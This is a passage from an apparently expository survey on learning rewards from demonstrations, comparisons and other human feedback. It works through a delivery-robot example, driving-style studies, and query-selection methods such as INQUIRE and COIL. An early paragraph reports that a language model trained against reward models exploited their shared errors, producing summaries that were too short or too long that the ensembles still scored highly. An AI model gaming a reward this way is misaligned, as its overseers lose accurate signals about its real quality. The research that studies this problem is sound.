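Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this gap is built into current methods for estimating uncertainty. The spread of an ensemble measures how much predictions vary among its members, so it misses any error they share. In their demonstration, an ensemble gets a curve wrong in a region with almost no noise because regularization has smoothed the curve too much. The members agree there, so the reported model uncertainty is low, and the error appears as noise in the data instead. The labels in this example are correct, and the flaw is in the training. Biased labels are harder to catch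 because a model can fit them perfectly.

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors among reward models for language models. They trained 25 reward models per task. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data but often disagreed about the responses that a language model produced after training against one of them. Ensembles of five reduced the language model's exploitation of reward errors, and did so more when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked against every ensemble. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and every member scored these summaries highly. The sub-networks of Metz and colleagues overlap inside one network and learn from the same feedback, so they probably share even more errors.

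Changing the measure of confidence doesn't solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) treats a model as confident when its internal representation of a step is far from a fixed default, but a model that has thoroughly learned a mistake also has representations far from the default.

Only evidence from outside a feedback type can reveal a bias in it. Merging the scores from separate reward models hides that evidence, because a merged score of 0 may mean that both models are indifferent or that one gives +1 and the other −1. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) propose that the agent should fall back on a broader distribution over reward functions when two learned rewards conflict.

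## What should a learner do when people demonstrate one thing and say they prefer another?

Suppose someone steers the delivery robot down the fast route, then watches recordings of the fast and wide routes and says the wide one is better. In the joystick example, a slip of the hand caused the same conflict, but slips average out over repeated demonstrations. A person whose reward is "clearance" and whose β is 2 steers down the wide route 59% of the time, the middle route 33% and the fast route 8%. Ten of their demonstrations might split six, three and one, which favours "clearance" over "balanced" by about 10 to 1, even with the slip included.

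Now suppose the person takes the fast route on all ten drives but says, all ten times they are asked, that the wide route is better. This is systematic conflict, a disagreement between feedback types that persists with more data because it isn't random error. Whatever made the person drive one way and answer the other will probably do so again.

### What fusion does with the conflict

The joystick table gave the belief after one demonstration and one comparison, with equal priors and β = 2 for both. The calculation follows.

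| | Speed | Balanced | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of steering down the fast route | 0.594 | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Probability of preferring wide to fast | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Product | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Posterior | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The robot takes the middle route, which the person neither drove nor chose.

The result depends on the assumed β. If the designer lowers it to 0.5 for demonstrations, the belief becomes 0.11, 0.38 and 0.51. "Clearance" is now the most probable, but the middle route still scores slightly higher than the wide one, 0.700 to 0.697. At 0.4 the robot takes the wide route. If the designer discounts the comparison instead, the robot takes the fast route, as in the joystick table. The designer can't determine from the two responses which discount is right.

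More data makes the problem worse. After ten demonstrations and ten comparisons at β = 2, the odds for "balanced" over either rival are more than 1,000 to 1. The learner is almost certain of a reward under which people take the middle route more often than any other, though this person has never taken it.

### Where the conflict comes from

| Cause | How it could happen on the routes | The learner's mistake |
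|---|---|---|
| Limited skill or controls | The joystick can't manage the turn into the wide corridor | It assumes the person could have shown any route |
| Habit | The person has walked the fast way for years and steers it without thinking | It takes a routine for a choice |
| Different standards | The person trusts themselves to dodge people, but not the robot | It uses one reward for two different questions |
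| Judging from video | The recording hides how slow the wide route feels | It takes the click for an informed judgement |
| A missing reward feature | The person steered at night, when the corridor was empty, and judged a daytime recording | It has no term for crowding |

Demonstrations are misleading when people lack skill or act out of habit, as are comparisons based on a poor recording. But when people apply different standards to demonstrating and comparing, or the reward function is missing a feature, both responses are sincere and correct, so trusting either one less throws away good evidence.

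### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Researchers have studied this conflict most directly in driving, because an obvious way to personalize a car is to record how its owner drives. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that users want a car whose driving style closely resembles their own.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that expectation on 15 students. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four stretches of driving, each in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out the jitter, because pilot participants had recognized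 their own struggles with the brake pedal. Passengers rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored every style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front.

People preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one stretch. On each stretch, between 80% and 93% picked the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they took for their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One passenger complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was driving in their own style.

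The p-value overstates the evidence. The main test treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent, which is the overcounting problem again. The gap was significant on only two of the four stretches, and on another the average choice was more aggressive than people's own driving. On that stretch, several participants had driven more defensively than the car meant to be defensive, so they had little room to choose a style more cautious than their own. People could only pick the best of four styles, so nobody knows what they would have chosen from a full range. The simulator also had no motion, which makes speed harder to feel.

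Later studies agree that copying the driver is often wrong, but disagree on whether people want a more cautious or a more aggressive car. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a model of driving style, then had 24 people ride in a moving simulator with a mimic of their own style, a more cautious version and a more aggressive version. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version and more than a fifth the aggressive one. People who scored high on conscientiousness tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the mimic, and people who reported driving fast tended to rate the aggressive car higher. These correlations are exploratory and come from a small sample, but they are evidence against a fixed correction such as "copy the driver, then slow down a little".

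*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that only some people preferred a style like their own. Most favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) instead interprets the literature as showing that drivers tend to prefer a style that matches their own, though it adds that most drivers don't know their preferred settings. Part of the disagreement may come from how studies judge similarity. If people like the style they believe is theirs, a study that asks them how similar a style is to their own will find a match, but a study that measures the similarity may find a difference.

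In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people 46 questions about their own driving and what they expected of a self-driving car. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that most wanted the car to drive like them, but less aggressively. The sample is much larger than Basu and colleagues', but the survey relies on people knowing how they drive, and many of Basu and colleagues' passengers didn't.

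### Testing whether any reward explains both

The learner has to detect a conflict before it can resolve it. Bobu and colleagues infer β together with the reward, and treat a low β under every candidate reward function as a sign that none of them explains the person's behavior. They tested this method on demonstrations and corrections separately, but it extends to a pair of sources.

In the route example, the learner can find the β that makes the ten fast trips and the ten answers of "wide" most probable under each candidate reward. If both feedback types share one β, the best value is 0 for all three candidates, so none of them explains the responses better than random choice. The person was perfectly consistent in each format, so this poor fit is a clear warning sign.

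The alarm disappears if each type of feedback has its own β, as recommended in the section on trust. The learner can then keep "speed", with a high β for demonstrations and a β of 0 for comparisons, which gives each trip-and-answer pair a probability of up to 1/2. Or it can keep "clearance" and treat the driving as random, which gives at most 1/3. Over ten pairs, the best fit for "speed" beats the best fit for "clearance" by 58 to 1, only because a demonstration is a choice among three routes and a comparison is a choice between two, so ten identical demonstrations are harder to explain as luck. That difference is unrelated to which source is right. To detect systematic conflict, a designer should therefore compare the shared-β fit with the separate-β fit, and look at the responses when the two fits diverge.

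Once a robot has flagged a problem, Bobu and colleagues suggest three responses, depending on the setting. A robot that shares a task with someone can stop and ask for clarification. An assistive robot can discard the input and carry on, though it may then ignore someone who had a good reason to intervene. A robot can also keep planning with its updated belief. At β = 0 this belief is the same as the prior, so the robot acts as if it had never received the feedback.

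The test can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong response model. In one task, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup close to a table. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table along the path, so the best-scoring motion was to lower the cup to the surface at once and slide it along. People lowered it gradually, which looked more natural to them. A single demonstration left it unclear what the person wanted, and only the 12 together indicated the right feature.

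A flexible reward function makes conflicts harder to detect. With only three candidate rewards, almost any conflict shows up. A neural network could find a reward that explains both sources, for example by using a detail that differs between live trips and recordings. Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their approach, and expect that only much more, and more varied, data would expose the problem.

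### Keeping both answers open

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start with two rewards the learner has already inferred, one from what a person does and one from what they say. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have named the toast to impress her friends, or she may eat the cake in moments of weakness. At least one of the inferred rewards is wrong, though the learner is confident in it. Multiplying the likelihoods then favors whichever reward is least implausible given both sources, and that reward may not reflect what Alice wants.

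One proposal is to keep a belief that covers both rewards. A simple version for the route example gives "speed" and "clearance" a probability of 0.5 each. The robot still takes the middle route, now as a hedge, because that route is worth 0.7 and the others are worth 0.5 on average. The learner expects to earn 0.3 more once it knows which reward is right. The fused learner is almost certain of "balanced" after ten pairs and expects to gain next to nothing from finding out, so it has no reason to ask.

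Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the belief from behaviour:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each from an agent that follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set as one person's behaviour.
4. Repeat many times, and use the resulting collection of rewards as the belief.

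Matching the simulated set means matching its average feature totals, so every reward in the collection leads to behaviour whose totals lie between those of the two sources. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, following any reward in the collection is therefore at least as good as following the worse source. This guarantee is modest, but it holds even when the learner doesn't know which source is wrong.

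If the simulated drivers rarely err, MIRD also finds no reward that favours the middle route. Every reward it finds for the robot produces some mixture of fast and wide trips. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates trajectories from every reward that can be made by taking each feature's weight from either source. The "speed" reward is (1, 0) and the "clearance" reward is (0, 1), so this adds (1, 1), under which the middle route is worth 1.4 and the other two are worth 1. The variant therefore covers a person who cares about both speed and clearance but expressed only one of them each time.

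A belief with broader coverage makes the agent more cautious. In a toy kitchen, an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent was also penalized for actions that closed off rewards it might later want. With MIRD's belief, it made dough, which can become either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF's belief, it left the flour alone in case pasta was the right choice. With the two rewards added together, it made cake or toast.

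The best behaviour depends on how wrong the sources may be, which the designer has to judge. In practice, agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes did nothing when the researchers made one reward much weaker than the other. The method also has to solve a new reward-learning problem for every sample. The researchers haven't tested it outside small environments with known rules, or combined it with a learner that asks questions, which is where a broad belief should be most useful.

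### Modelling the bias

The learner can also model the cause of the disagreement, as it did with the misunderstanding about the fast corridor. A fitted β can't represent a person who drives the same way regardless of what they want, so the learner must model that habit explicitly.

In the earlier example of ten trips and ten answers, with β = 2, one designer might allow a 50% chance that the person always steers down the fast route out of habit. Another designer, who suspects the answers, might allow a 50% chance that the person always says "wide" to sound considerate.

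| Assumption | Speed | Balanced | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only independent random errors | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% chance of habit in the driving | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% chance of politeness in the answers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The same 20 responses make the learner nearly certain of three different rewards, depending on which bias model it assumes. More responses of the same kind would only strengthen each conclusion, so the evidence for a bias model has to come from somewhere else. The learner could reuse the calibration phase from the section on trust. If the person still takes the fast route after someone tells them to act as if only clearance mattered, the cause is the controls or habit. Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can get such a model fully right, so they prefer a method that tolerates errors. The driving evidence supports them, because *MAVERIC*'s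 passengers wanted corrections in opposite directions.

### Trusting behaviour or trusting judgement

The argument for trusting behaviour is that people live with the consequences of what they do. Someone who takes the fast route arrives sooner but has to put up with the squeeze, while someone who says they prefer the wide route gives up nothing by saying so. People may also answer to make a good impression, and watching a recording doesn't let them feel the motion or the wait. Designers of recommender systems face the same choice between what people click on and what they say they want to see, and clicks are far more plentiful.

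The reply is that people's behaviour reflects the controls, the moment and their role, as well as their preferences. Alice's cake may be a lapse she would like help with, and a system that learns from her lapses will serve her more cake. In the driving studies, the driver and the passenger are in different situations, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. A person's driving may therefore show how they like to drive, but not how they want the car to drive them.

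The case for stated judgement is that it concerns the machine's behaviour itself, and a person can compare two rides without being able to drive well in either style. Basu and colleagues' passengers rated rides they had just experienced, without knowing whose driving style each one used. Their opinion of a ride can be sound even if they were wrong about whose style it was, so the objection that people misjudge their own style matters less than it seems.

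Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence. People can choose only among the options they are shown, and a simulator without motion may make a driving style seem gentler than it would on a road. Survey answers about an imaginary car are even weaker evidence.

When a machine will act on someone's behalf, people's judgements of behaviour they have experienced seem a better default than their demonstrations, because the judgements match how the reward will be used. Demonstrations are still good evidence about how to do the task at all. The case for this default is weaker for Alice, because her choice of food affects only her and her stated wish may not be her considered one.

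A designer can sometimes avoid choosing between demonstrations and stated preferences by observing people while they use the system. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence inconclusive on whether drivers want a car to copy their own style, and learn instead from what drivers do while the car controls its own speed. If someone presses the accelerator because the car brakes too early for a speed limit, the system changes its speed plan for that stretch of road. It shifts the correction earlier by up to three seconds of driving to allow for reaction time, then averages it with the original plan because people tend to overreact. If the car plans 50 km/h and the driver pushes it to 60, the next trip uses about 55. If the driver pushes it to 60 again, the plan moves to 57.5.

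This average is a compromise, like the robot's middle route, but the driver experiences it and can reject it. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, the adaptive system significantly raised satisfaction and reduced interventions compared with the fixed one. The participants all came from one organisation and drove a preset route. The system adjusts speeds directly without learning a reward, so what it learns on one bend doesn't carry over to another.

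### Asking the person

The most direct remedy is to ask the person, and some conflicts can't be resolved any other way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that books flights for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If the assistant adds the two inferred rewards, it weights cost and time equally and books the five-hour flight. But each of the four flights is best under some trade-off between cost and time, so the assistant has good reason to ask her before booking.

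The wording of the learner's question matters. If a car asks "Should I drive like you?", people who would dislike a copy of their driving will probably still say yes, because the style they have in mind is not their own. Basu and colleagues' results suggest showing people two rides and asking which one they would want every day. Asking can also reveal why a demonstration differs from a stated preference. If the robot's owner explains that they steered down the fast route because it was midnight, the learner needs a new feature, and choosing between the candidate rewards would not have helped.

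Each question takes the person's time, and a robot that asks about every disagreement will annoy its users. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions should be relevant and timely, so a household robot shouldn't ask about the colour of the walls while it is baking a cake.

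## How should a learner decide which type of feedback to ask for next?

Questions take people's time, so a learner that can ask for several feedback types should prefer the one that teaches it most for the effort. Jeon and colleagues derive a measure of this from their choice formula. For every type, the learner already has a choice set and a probability for each option, so it can compute the expected information gain of any request:

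gain = Σ P(r) · P(c | r) · log₂[P(c | r) / P(c)]

The sum runs over every candidate reward r and every possible answer c. P(c) is the probability the learner assigns to answer c before asking, averaged over the candidate rewards. The formula is the same for every feedback type, so the scores for a drive through the building and a mouse click are in the same unit.

### Counting bits on the three routes

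If "speed", "balanced" and "clearance" are equally likely, the delivery robot needs log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to identify the right one. As before, the information gained from a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the part of that uncertainty that comes from noise in the person's answers. The thumbs row below uses the earlier rating model, in which a route with a reward of 0.5 is equally likely to get a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

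| Request | Uncertainty about the answer | Person's own noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, β = 2 | 1.58 | 1.36 | 0.22 bits |
| Fast or wide?, β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 bits |
| Thumbs up or down for the fast route, β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 bits |
| Demonstration, no errors | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Fast or wide?, no errors | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 bits |

The reversal comes from noise in people's responses. At β = 2, this noise accounts for most of the uncertainty about a demonstration. When people stop making errors, the noise disappears and one drive identifies the candidate. The comparison still has some noise even then, because a "balanced" person doesn't care whether the robot goes fast or wide and picks at random.

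### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested a learner that could choose between these two types. They built eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 coloured squares, in which the reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in each square. The learner asked its questions in four of the worlds, each with ten pairs of start and goal, and was tested in the other four. It asked ten questions, and they averaged the results over 50 randomly chosen true rewards.

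Demonstrations shrank the feasible reward set quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons shrank it more slowly but further. The learner with access to both asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended with a smaller feasible set and lower regret than the learner that used only demonstrations, and it reached that point with fewer questions than the learner that used only comparisons.

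A version of the route example with continuous weights shows why the order is this way. Suppose the clearance weight c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and people make no errors. They demonstrate the fast route if c is below 0.3, the wide route if it's above 0.7, and the middle route otherwise. A demonstration gives 1.57 bits, and the best comparison, wide against fast, gives 1. If the person demonstrates the middle route, a second demonstration gives 0 bits, because every remaining value of c would produce the same one. The comparison still gives 1 bit, because it splits the remaining range in half. Comparisons can also include routes that nobody would ever demonstrate.

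The paper presents the experiment as maximizing information gain, but the learner used a related rule, which assumed error-free answers and picked the type that would leave the smallest feasible set. The rule also judged a demonstration by its average outcome and a comparison by its worst outcome, which favors demonstrations whenever no comparison splits the set evenly. Assuming error-free answers favors demonstrations further, since Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative from the start when people are noisy. So the experiment is better evidence for calculating which type to request than for any fixed order.

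### INQUIRE

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, extended the choice to four types: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and a thumbs up or down. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner's belief is a set of sampled weight vectors. Each round goes as follows:

1. The robot finds itself in some starting state, which it can't choose, and generates a set of random trajectories from there.
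2. It computes the exponentiated reward of every trajectory under every sampled weight vector. All four types use these same numbers, which keeps the calculation manageable.
3. It lists the possible requests for each type. There is one for a demonstration (anything in the set), one per pair of trajectories for a comparison, and one per trajectory for a correction or a thumbs up or down.
4. It computes the expected information gain of each request and keeps the best one of each type.
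5. It divides each of those gains by the logarithm of that type's cost and makes the request with the highest result.
6. It adds the answer to all the earlier ones and refits the weight vectors, starting each from a random point and adjusting it until the feedback so far is as probable as possible.

The final step finds probable weights without sampling from the posterior, so the spread of the vectors is only a rough measure of the robot's remaining uncertainty.

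The response models also differ between feedback types in ways that affect the scores. A thumbs up has the same likelihood as a demonstration of that trajectory, as if the person had picked it over all others. But the simulated teacher gave a thumbs up to anything in roughly the top quarter, so the learner treated decent trajectories as the best ones. For corrections, the printed formula gives each possible improvement the probability that it beats the robot's trajectory. Those probabilities don't add up to 1 over all the improvements, which would inflate the score for corrections. INQUIRE didn't favour corrections in most tasks, so the software may rescale the probabilities.

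Fitzgerald and colleagues ran four simulated tasks with 20 questions each. The table shows what INQUIRE asked for when every type cost the same.

| Task | Weights to learn | What INQUIRE asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a list of weights directly (no demonstrations allowed) | 8 | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons |
| Steering a simple simulated system | 8 | One demonstration, then comparisons |
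| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons with an occasional demonstration |
| Placing pizza toppings | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons |

They then assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a thumbs up or down. With these costs, INQUIRE asked for a thumbs up or down more often at the start of the steering task, midway through the weight-estimation task and throughout the landing task.

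The experiments compared INQUIRE with four learners that each used a single type of feedback, and with DemPref, which took three demonstrations and then asked for comparisons chosen by volume removal. INQUIRE had the best average across the tasks, both in how close its weights were to the true ones and in how well the resulting behaviour scored. It did best when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting state. A perfect demonstrator gives much the same demonstration each time from the same state, so DemPref probably learned little from its second and third demonstrations there.

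Every run started with no feedback, so the experiments show how INQUIRE's choice changes as answers come in, but not what it would choose for a robot that starts with a good or badly wrong idea of the reward. The experiments also didn't compare INQUIRE with a fixed schedule of one demonstration followed by comparisons chosen by information gain. In three of the four tasks, INQUIRE itself chose one demonstration and then comparisons, which is close to what Palan and colleagues had already recommended. The fixed schedule might have done about as well, so it's hard to tell how much of INQUIRE's lead came from choosing the type of feedback and how much from choosing better comparisons.

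The teacher also made no mistakes, and the learner assumed β = 20 for every type of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using a separate β for each type.

The form of the reward function also affects which type of feedback a learner should ask for. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) compares a reward that only weighs features against one another with one that also includes a learned preferred value for each feature, such as a particular distance from a wall. The learner with the richer reward asked for a wider mix of feedback types. Learners generally did best when their form of reward matched the teacher's, and an in-person study had broadly similar results.

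### What an answer costs

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost is a strange choice. In the route example with β = 10, a demonstration gives 1.08 bits at a cost of 20, and a comparison gives 0.67 bits at a cost of 10. The comparison gives more information per unit of cost (0.067 bits against 0.054), but the demonstration scores higher when the bits are divided by the logarithm of the cost (0.36 against 0.29). The result also depends on the units of cost. If the same four costs were written as 4, 3, 2 and 1, the learner would divide by zero for a thumbs up or down, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Dividing by the cost itself avoids this problem.

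Neither version determines when to stop asking, because some request always has the best ratio. The stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues instead subtracts the cost from the gain.

Both rules need measurements of how much effort each type of feedback takes, and Fitzgerald and colleagues offer their figures only as an example. The best measurement comes from *Asking Smarter Questions*, which used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people answered comparison questions about how a robot arm should carry a cup of coffee. The researchers compared their workload scores with those of 12 other people from an earlier study, who had guided a robot arm by hand.

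| Workload score (mean) | Comparisons | Guiding the arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, leaving out physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The physical gap is large, as expected, because one group pushed a machine around while the other clicked on simulated motions. The other two rows are more useful to a designer. Comparisons weren't measurably less mentally demanding, though 12 people per group is too few to reliably detect a moderate difference. The two groups came from different studies, so differences in people or set-up may explain part of any gap. The scores also describe a whole session, while a learner choosing its next question needs an estimate of the effort for one more answer. INQUIRE assumes a demonstration takes twice as much effort as a comparison, which is far below the physical ratio of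 about 8 to 1 and above the overall ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

The effort a type of feedback takes can also vary with how the learner asks for it. In the same study, the robot sometimes named the feature it was unsure about before asking for a comparison. This significantly lowered people's workload and made the questions easier to answer. It didn't significantly change which version people ranked highest, and some participants disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

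Questions chosen to be informative can also be harder on people than random ones. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that they can seem arbitrary and misleading to the person answering. According to another study, active learners tire their teachers with difficult questions and frequent changes of context. A learner that alternates between types of feedback would add to those changes, which a fixed penalty per type doesn't account for.

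### Dividing a budget between ratings and comparisons

The trade-off between ratings and comparisons is easiest to work out in a bandit problem, in which the learner chooses repeatedly among fixed options and there are no states. Suppose each rating equals the route's reward plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If two routes differ by a small gap Δ, the better one wins a comparison with a probability of about ½ + βΔ/4. To separate the two routes by two standard errors, the learner needs about

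16σ² / Δ² ratings in total, or 16 / (β²Δ²) comparisons

With β = 2 and a reward gap of 0.2, the learner needs 100 comparisons. It would need only 25 ratings if σ = 0.25, but 400 if σ = 1. Ratings give more information per answer when σ is below 1/β.

Having more options favours ratings, because each rating of the leading route helps compare it with every other route, while a comparison directly informs only one pair. With many rivals and a leader that has already been rated well, ratings remain the better choice until σ reaches about 2/β. The better type can also differ between options. People may rate a route they walk every day quite precisely, but need to see two unfamiliar routes side by side. So the learner should choose the type of feedback separately for each option, taking into account the time or money each answer takes.

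All of this assumes that people's errors are random. If their standards drift over a long session, averaging repeated ratings doesn't remove the drift. Comparisons are less affected because the person judges both routes at the same time.

### Looking further ahead

The methods described so far each pick the best next question, which undervalues teaching whose benefit comes later. Suppose a delivery takes 8 units of effort if the person makes it, teaching the robot takes 20, and each delivery by the robot then takes 1. For a single delivery, teaching would bring the total to 21, so the person should make it. For five similar deliveries, the total is 25 with teaching and 40 if the person makes them all. A robot that considers each delivery separately compares 21 with 8 every time and never asks to be taught.

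Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, plan over the whole list of tasks. They borrow a problem from operations research in which a company decides where to open warehouses. Each warehouse has an opening cost, each customer has a delivery cost from each warehouse, and the company minimizes the total. Their planner, COIL, treats tasks as customers and possible actions as warehouses:

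- Asking the person to do a task has a fixed cost and serves only that task.
- Asking the person to teach a skill costs more to "open", but the skill can serve later tasks that resemble the one it was taught on.
- Using a skill the robot already has costs nothing to open.

The delivery cost combines the robot's effort and the expected penalties for doing the task unsafely or in a way the person dislikes. Standard algorithms find a plan whose cost is provably within a known factor of the lowest possible, and their running time stays practical as the list grows.

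The robot can also ask how the person wants a task done. COIL replans for each answer the person might give and averages the resulting costs. If that average plus the cost of asking is no more than the cost of the current plan, the robot asks. Suppose a wrong guess about the route costs 10 per delivery, the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer either of two routes, and a question costs 6. Guessing costs 5 on average for one delivery, so the robot shouldn't ask, but it costs 25 on average for five deliveries, so the robot should.

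COIL also tracks whether teaching works. If it initially estimates that a lesson has a 50% chance of success, two failures lower the estimate to 25%, and it may leave such tasks to the person. Vats and colleagues report total costs 12% to 20% lower than the best competing method in simulated manipulation tasks, and 23% lower with a real robot packing objects from a conveyor.

This planner solves a narrower problem than the rest of the section covers. It plans across many tasks but only one question ahead, and even this is computationally hard. It also treats a preference as one of a few settings that the person can reveal in a single answer, rather than refining a reward function from noisy evidence. The same reasoning still applies to reward learning, since a demonstration that takes a lot of effort now may be worthwhile if it helps with every later task that shares the reward.

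### When the response model is wrong

A learner computes expected information gain from its own response model, so an error in that model distorts both which question it asks and how it interprets the answer. Suppose people steer badly, with a true β of 0.5 for demonstrations, while the learner assumes β = 10 for everything. It computes an expected gain of 1.08 bits from a demonstration and 0.67 bits from the best comparison, so it asks for a demonstration, whose true expected gain is 0.02 bits.

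About a quarter of the time, a person whose reward is "clearance" will then demonstrate the fast route. The learner's belief becomes 0.90 for "speed", 0.10 for "balanced" and almost nothing for "clearance". When it scores its options again, it estimates that another demonstration is worth 0.27 bits, a comparison of the middle and fast routes 0.26, and a comparison of the fast and wide routes only 0.19. So it asks for a second demonstration from someone who can't steer. The fast-wide comparison would most directly expose the mistake, but it ranks last because the learner expects to gain little information by checking a belief it already holds with confidence.

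A missing feature has a similar effect, as DemPref's decline in Mehta and Losey's simulation showed. More informative questions don't help if they provide information about the wrong thing.

*Asking Smarter Questions* addresses a related problem, in which the person giving a demonstration attends to some features and neglects others. A standard learner trusts the whole demonstration at first, then uses its early comparisons to correct the resulting errors. The paper's method keeps what the demonstration taught about the well-demonstrated features, discards it for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the neglected features, with no change to the selection rule. In two simulated arm tasks, this method beat the standard learner's score by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, and the largest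 gain was 30.8%. It also learned significantly better in the 12-person study, but the researchers told the robot which features had been neglected, and a deployed robot would have to work that out itself.

When the diagnosis is wrong, the robot discards good evidence and starts out worse. Telling people to focus on the neglected feature also backfired in simulation when only one feature was neglected. Performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

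Better estimates of β help when the response model is wrong, but a designer also needs a check that doesn't rely on the model. The designer can record the probability the learner assigned to each answer before receiving it, then look for too many unlikely answers. The designer can also set aside a few questions for whichever type of feedback the learner isn't asking for. Without those questions, a learner that settles on one type can't detect the kind of conflict between demonstrations and stated preferences seen in the driving studies.

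### Letting the person choose

The person may be better able to choose the type of feedback, because they know whether they can steer the robot and whether a recording shows them enough. But they don't know where the learner's estimate of the reward is uncertain, so a type that suits them may give the learner little information.

Jeon and colleagues' model of meta-choice can recover some of that loss. It assumes that a person picks feedback type i with a probability proportional to

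exp(β₀ · average reward of the trajectories that type i would lead to)

where β₀ measures how sensibly people choose between types. In one layout of their grid world, every correction passes through the lava, so stopping is best, and a person who stops the robot shows that lava matters a great deal. In another, a correction can avoid the lava, and a person who corrects the robot when they could have stopped it shows that reaching the goal matters.

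The learner also has to guess β₀, which measures how sensibly a person chooses the type of feedback to give. When the simulated people chose moderately sensibly (β₀ between 2.5 and 7.5), a wrong guess barely changed the learner's belief about the reward. Serious errors arose only when the choice of type carried no information about the reward.

That may be common, because people also choose what is easy. Someone may press stop because the button is close, or skip a correction because the robot's arm is heavy. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include the person's effort, but this would need the same measurements of effort that INQUIRE lacks. More simply, the learner could find the feedback types whose expected information gain is nearly equal and let the person pick among them. The learner then loses little information whichever they choose, and it can safely assume they chose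 for convenience.

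## How can a learner combine teachers of unequal skill?

Most of the learners described so far had one person to ask, but real projects collect feedback from many. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that almost all deployed systems treat this feedback as though it came from a single person. Three well-known language-model projects did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

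The simplest fix is to keep the usual comparison formula and a single shared reward, but give each teacher their own β. As with a β for each feedback type, the learner must either estimate these values or be given them.

### Working out who is reliable

Suppose Ann and Bo compare the same three pairs of routes for the delivery robot. Ann prefers wide to fast, middle to fast, and wide to middle. Bo gives the same answers except that he prefers fast to wide. This disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is more skilled. But Ann's answers form a ranking and Bo's form a cycle, which suggests that Bo's β is low, as a cycle did for a single teacher. If the three candidate rewards are equally probable, and each teacher's β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5, Bayes' rule gives the following.

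| Ann's β | Bo's β | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.08 |

Ann is nearly eight times as likely as Bo to be the only reliable teacher. The learner gives "clearance" a probability of 0.68. If it had assumed β = 5 for both teachers, it would have given "balanced" 0.70, because a reliable teacher with the "clearance" reward would almost never say that fast beats wide.

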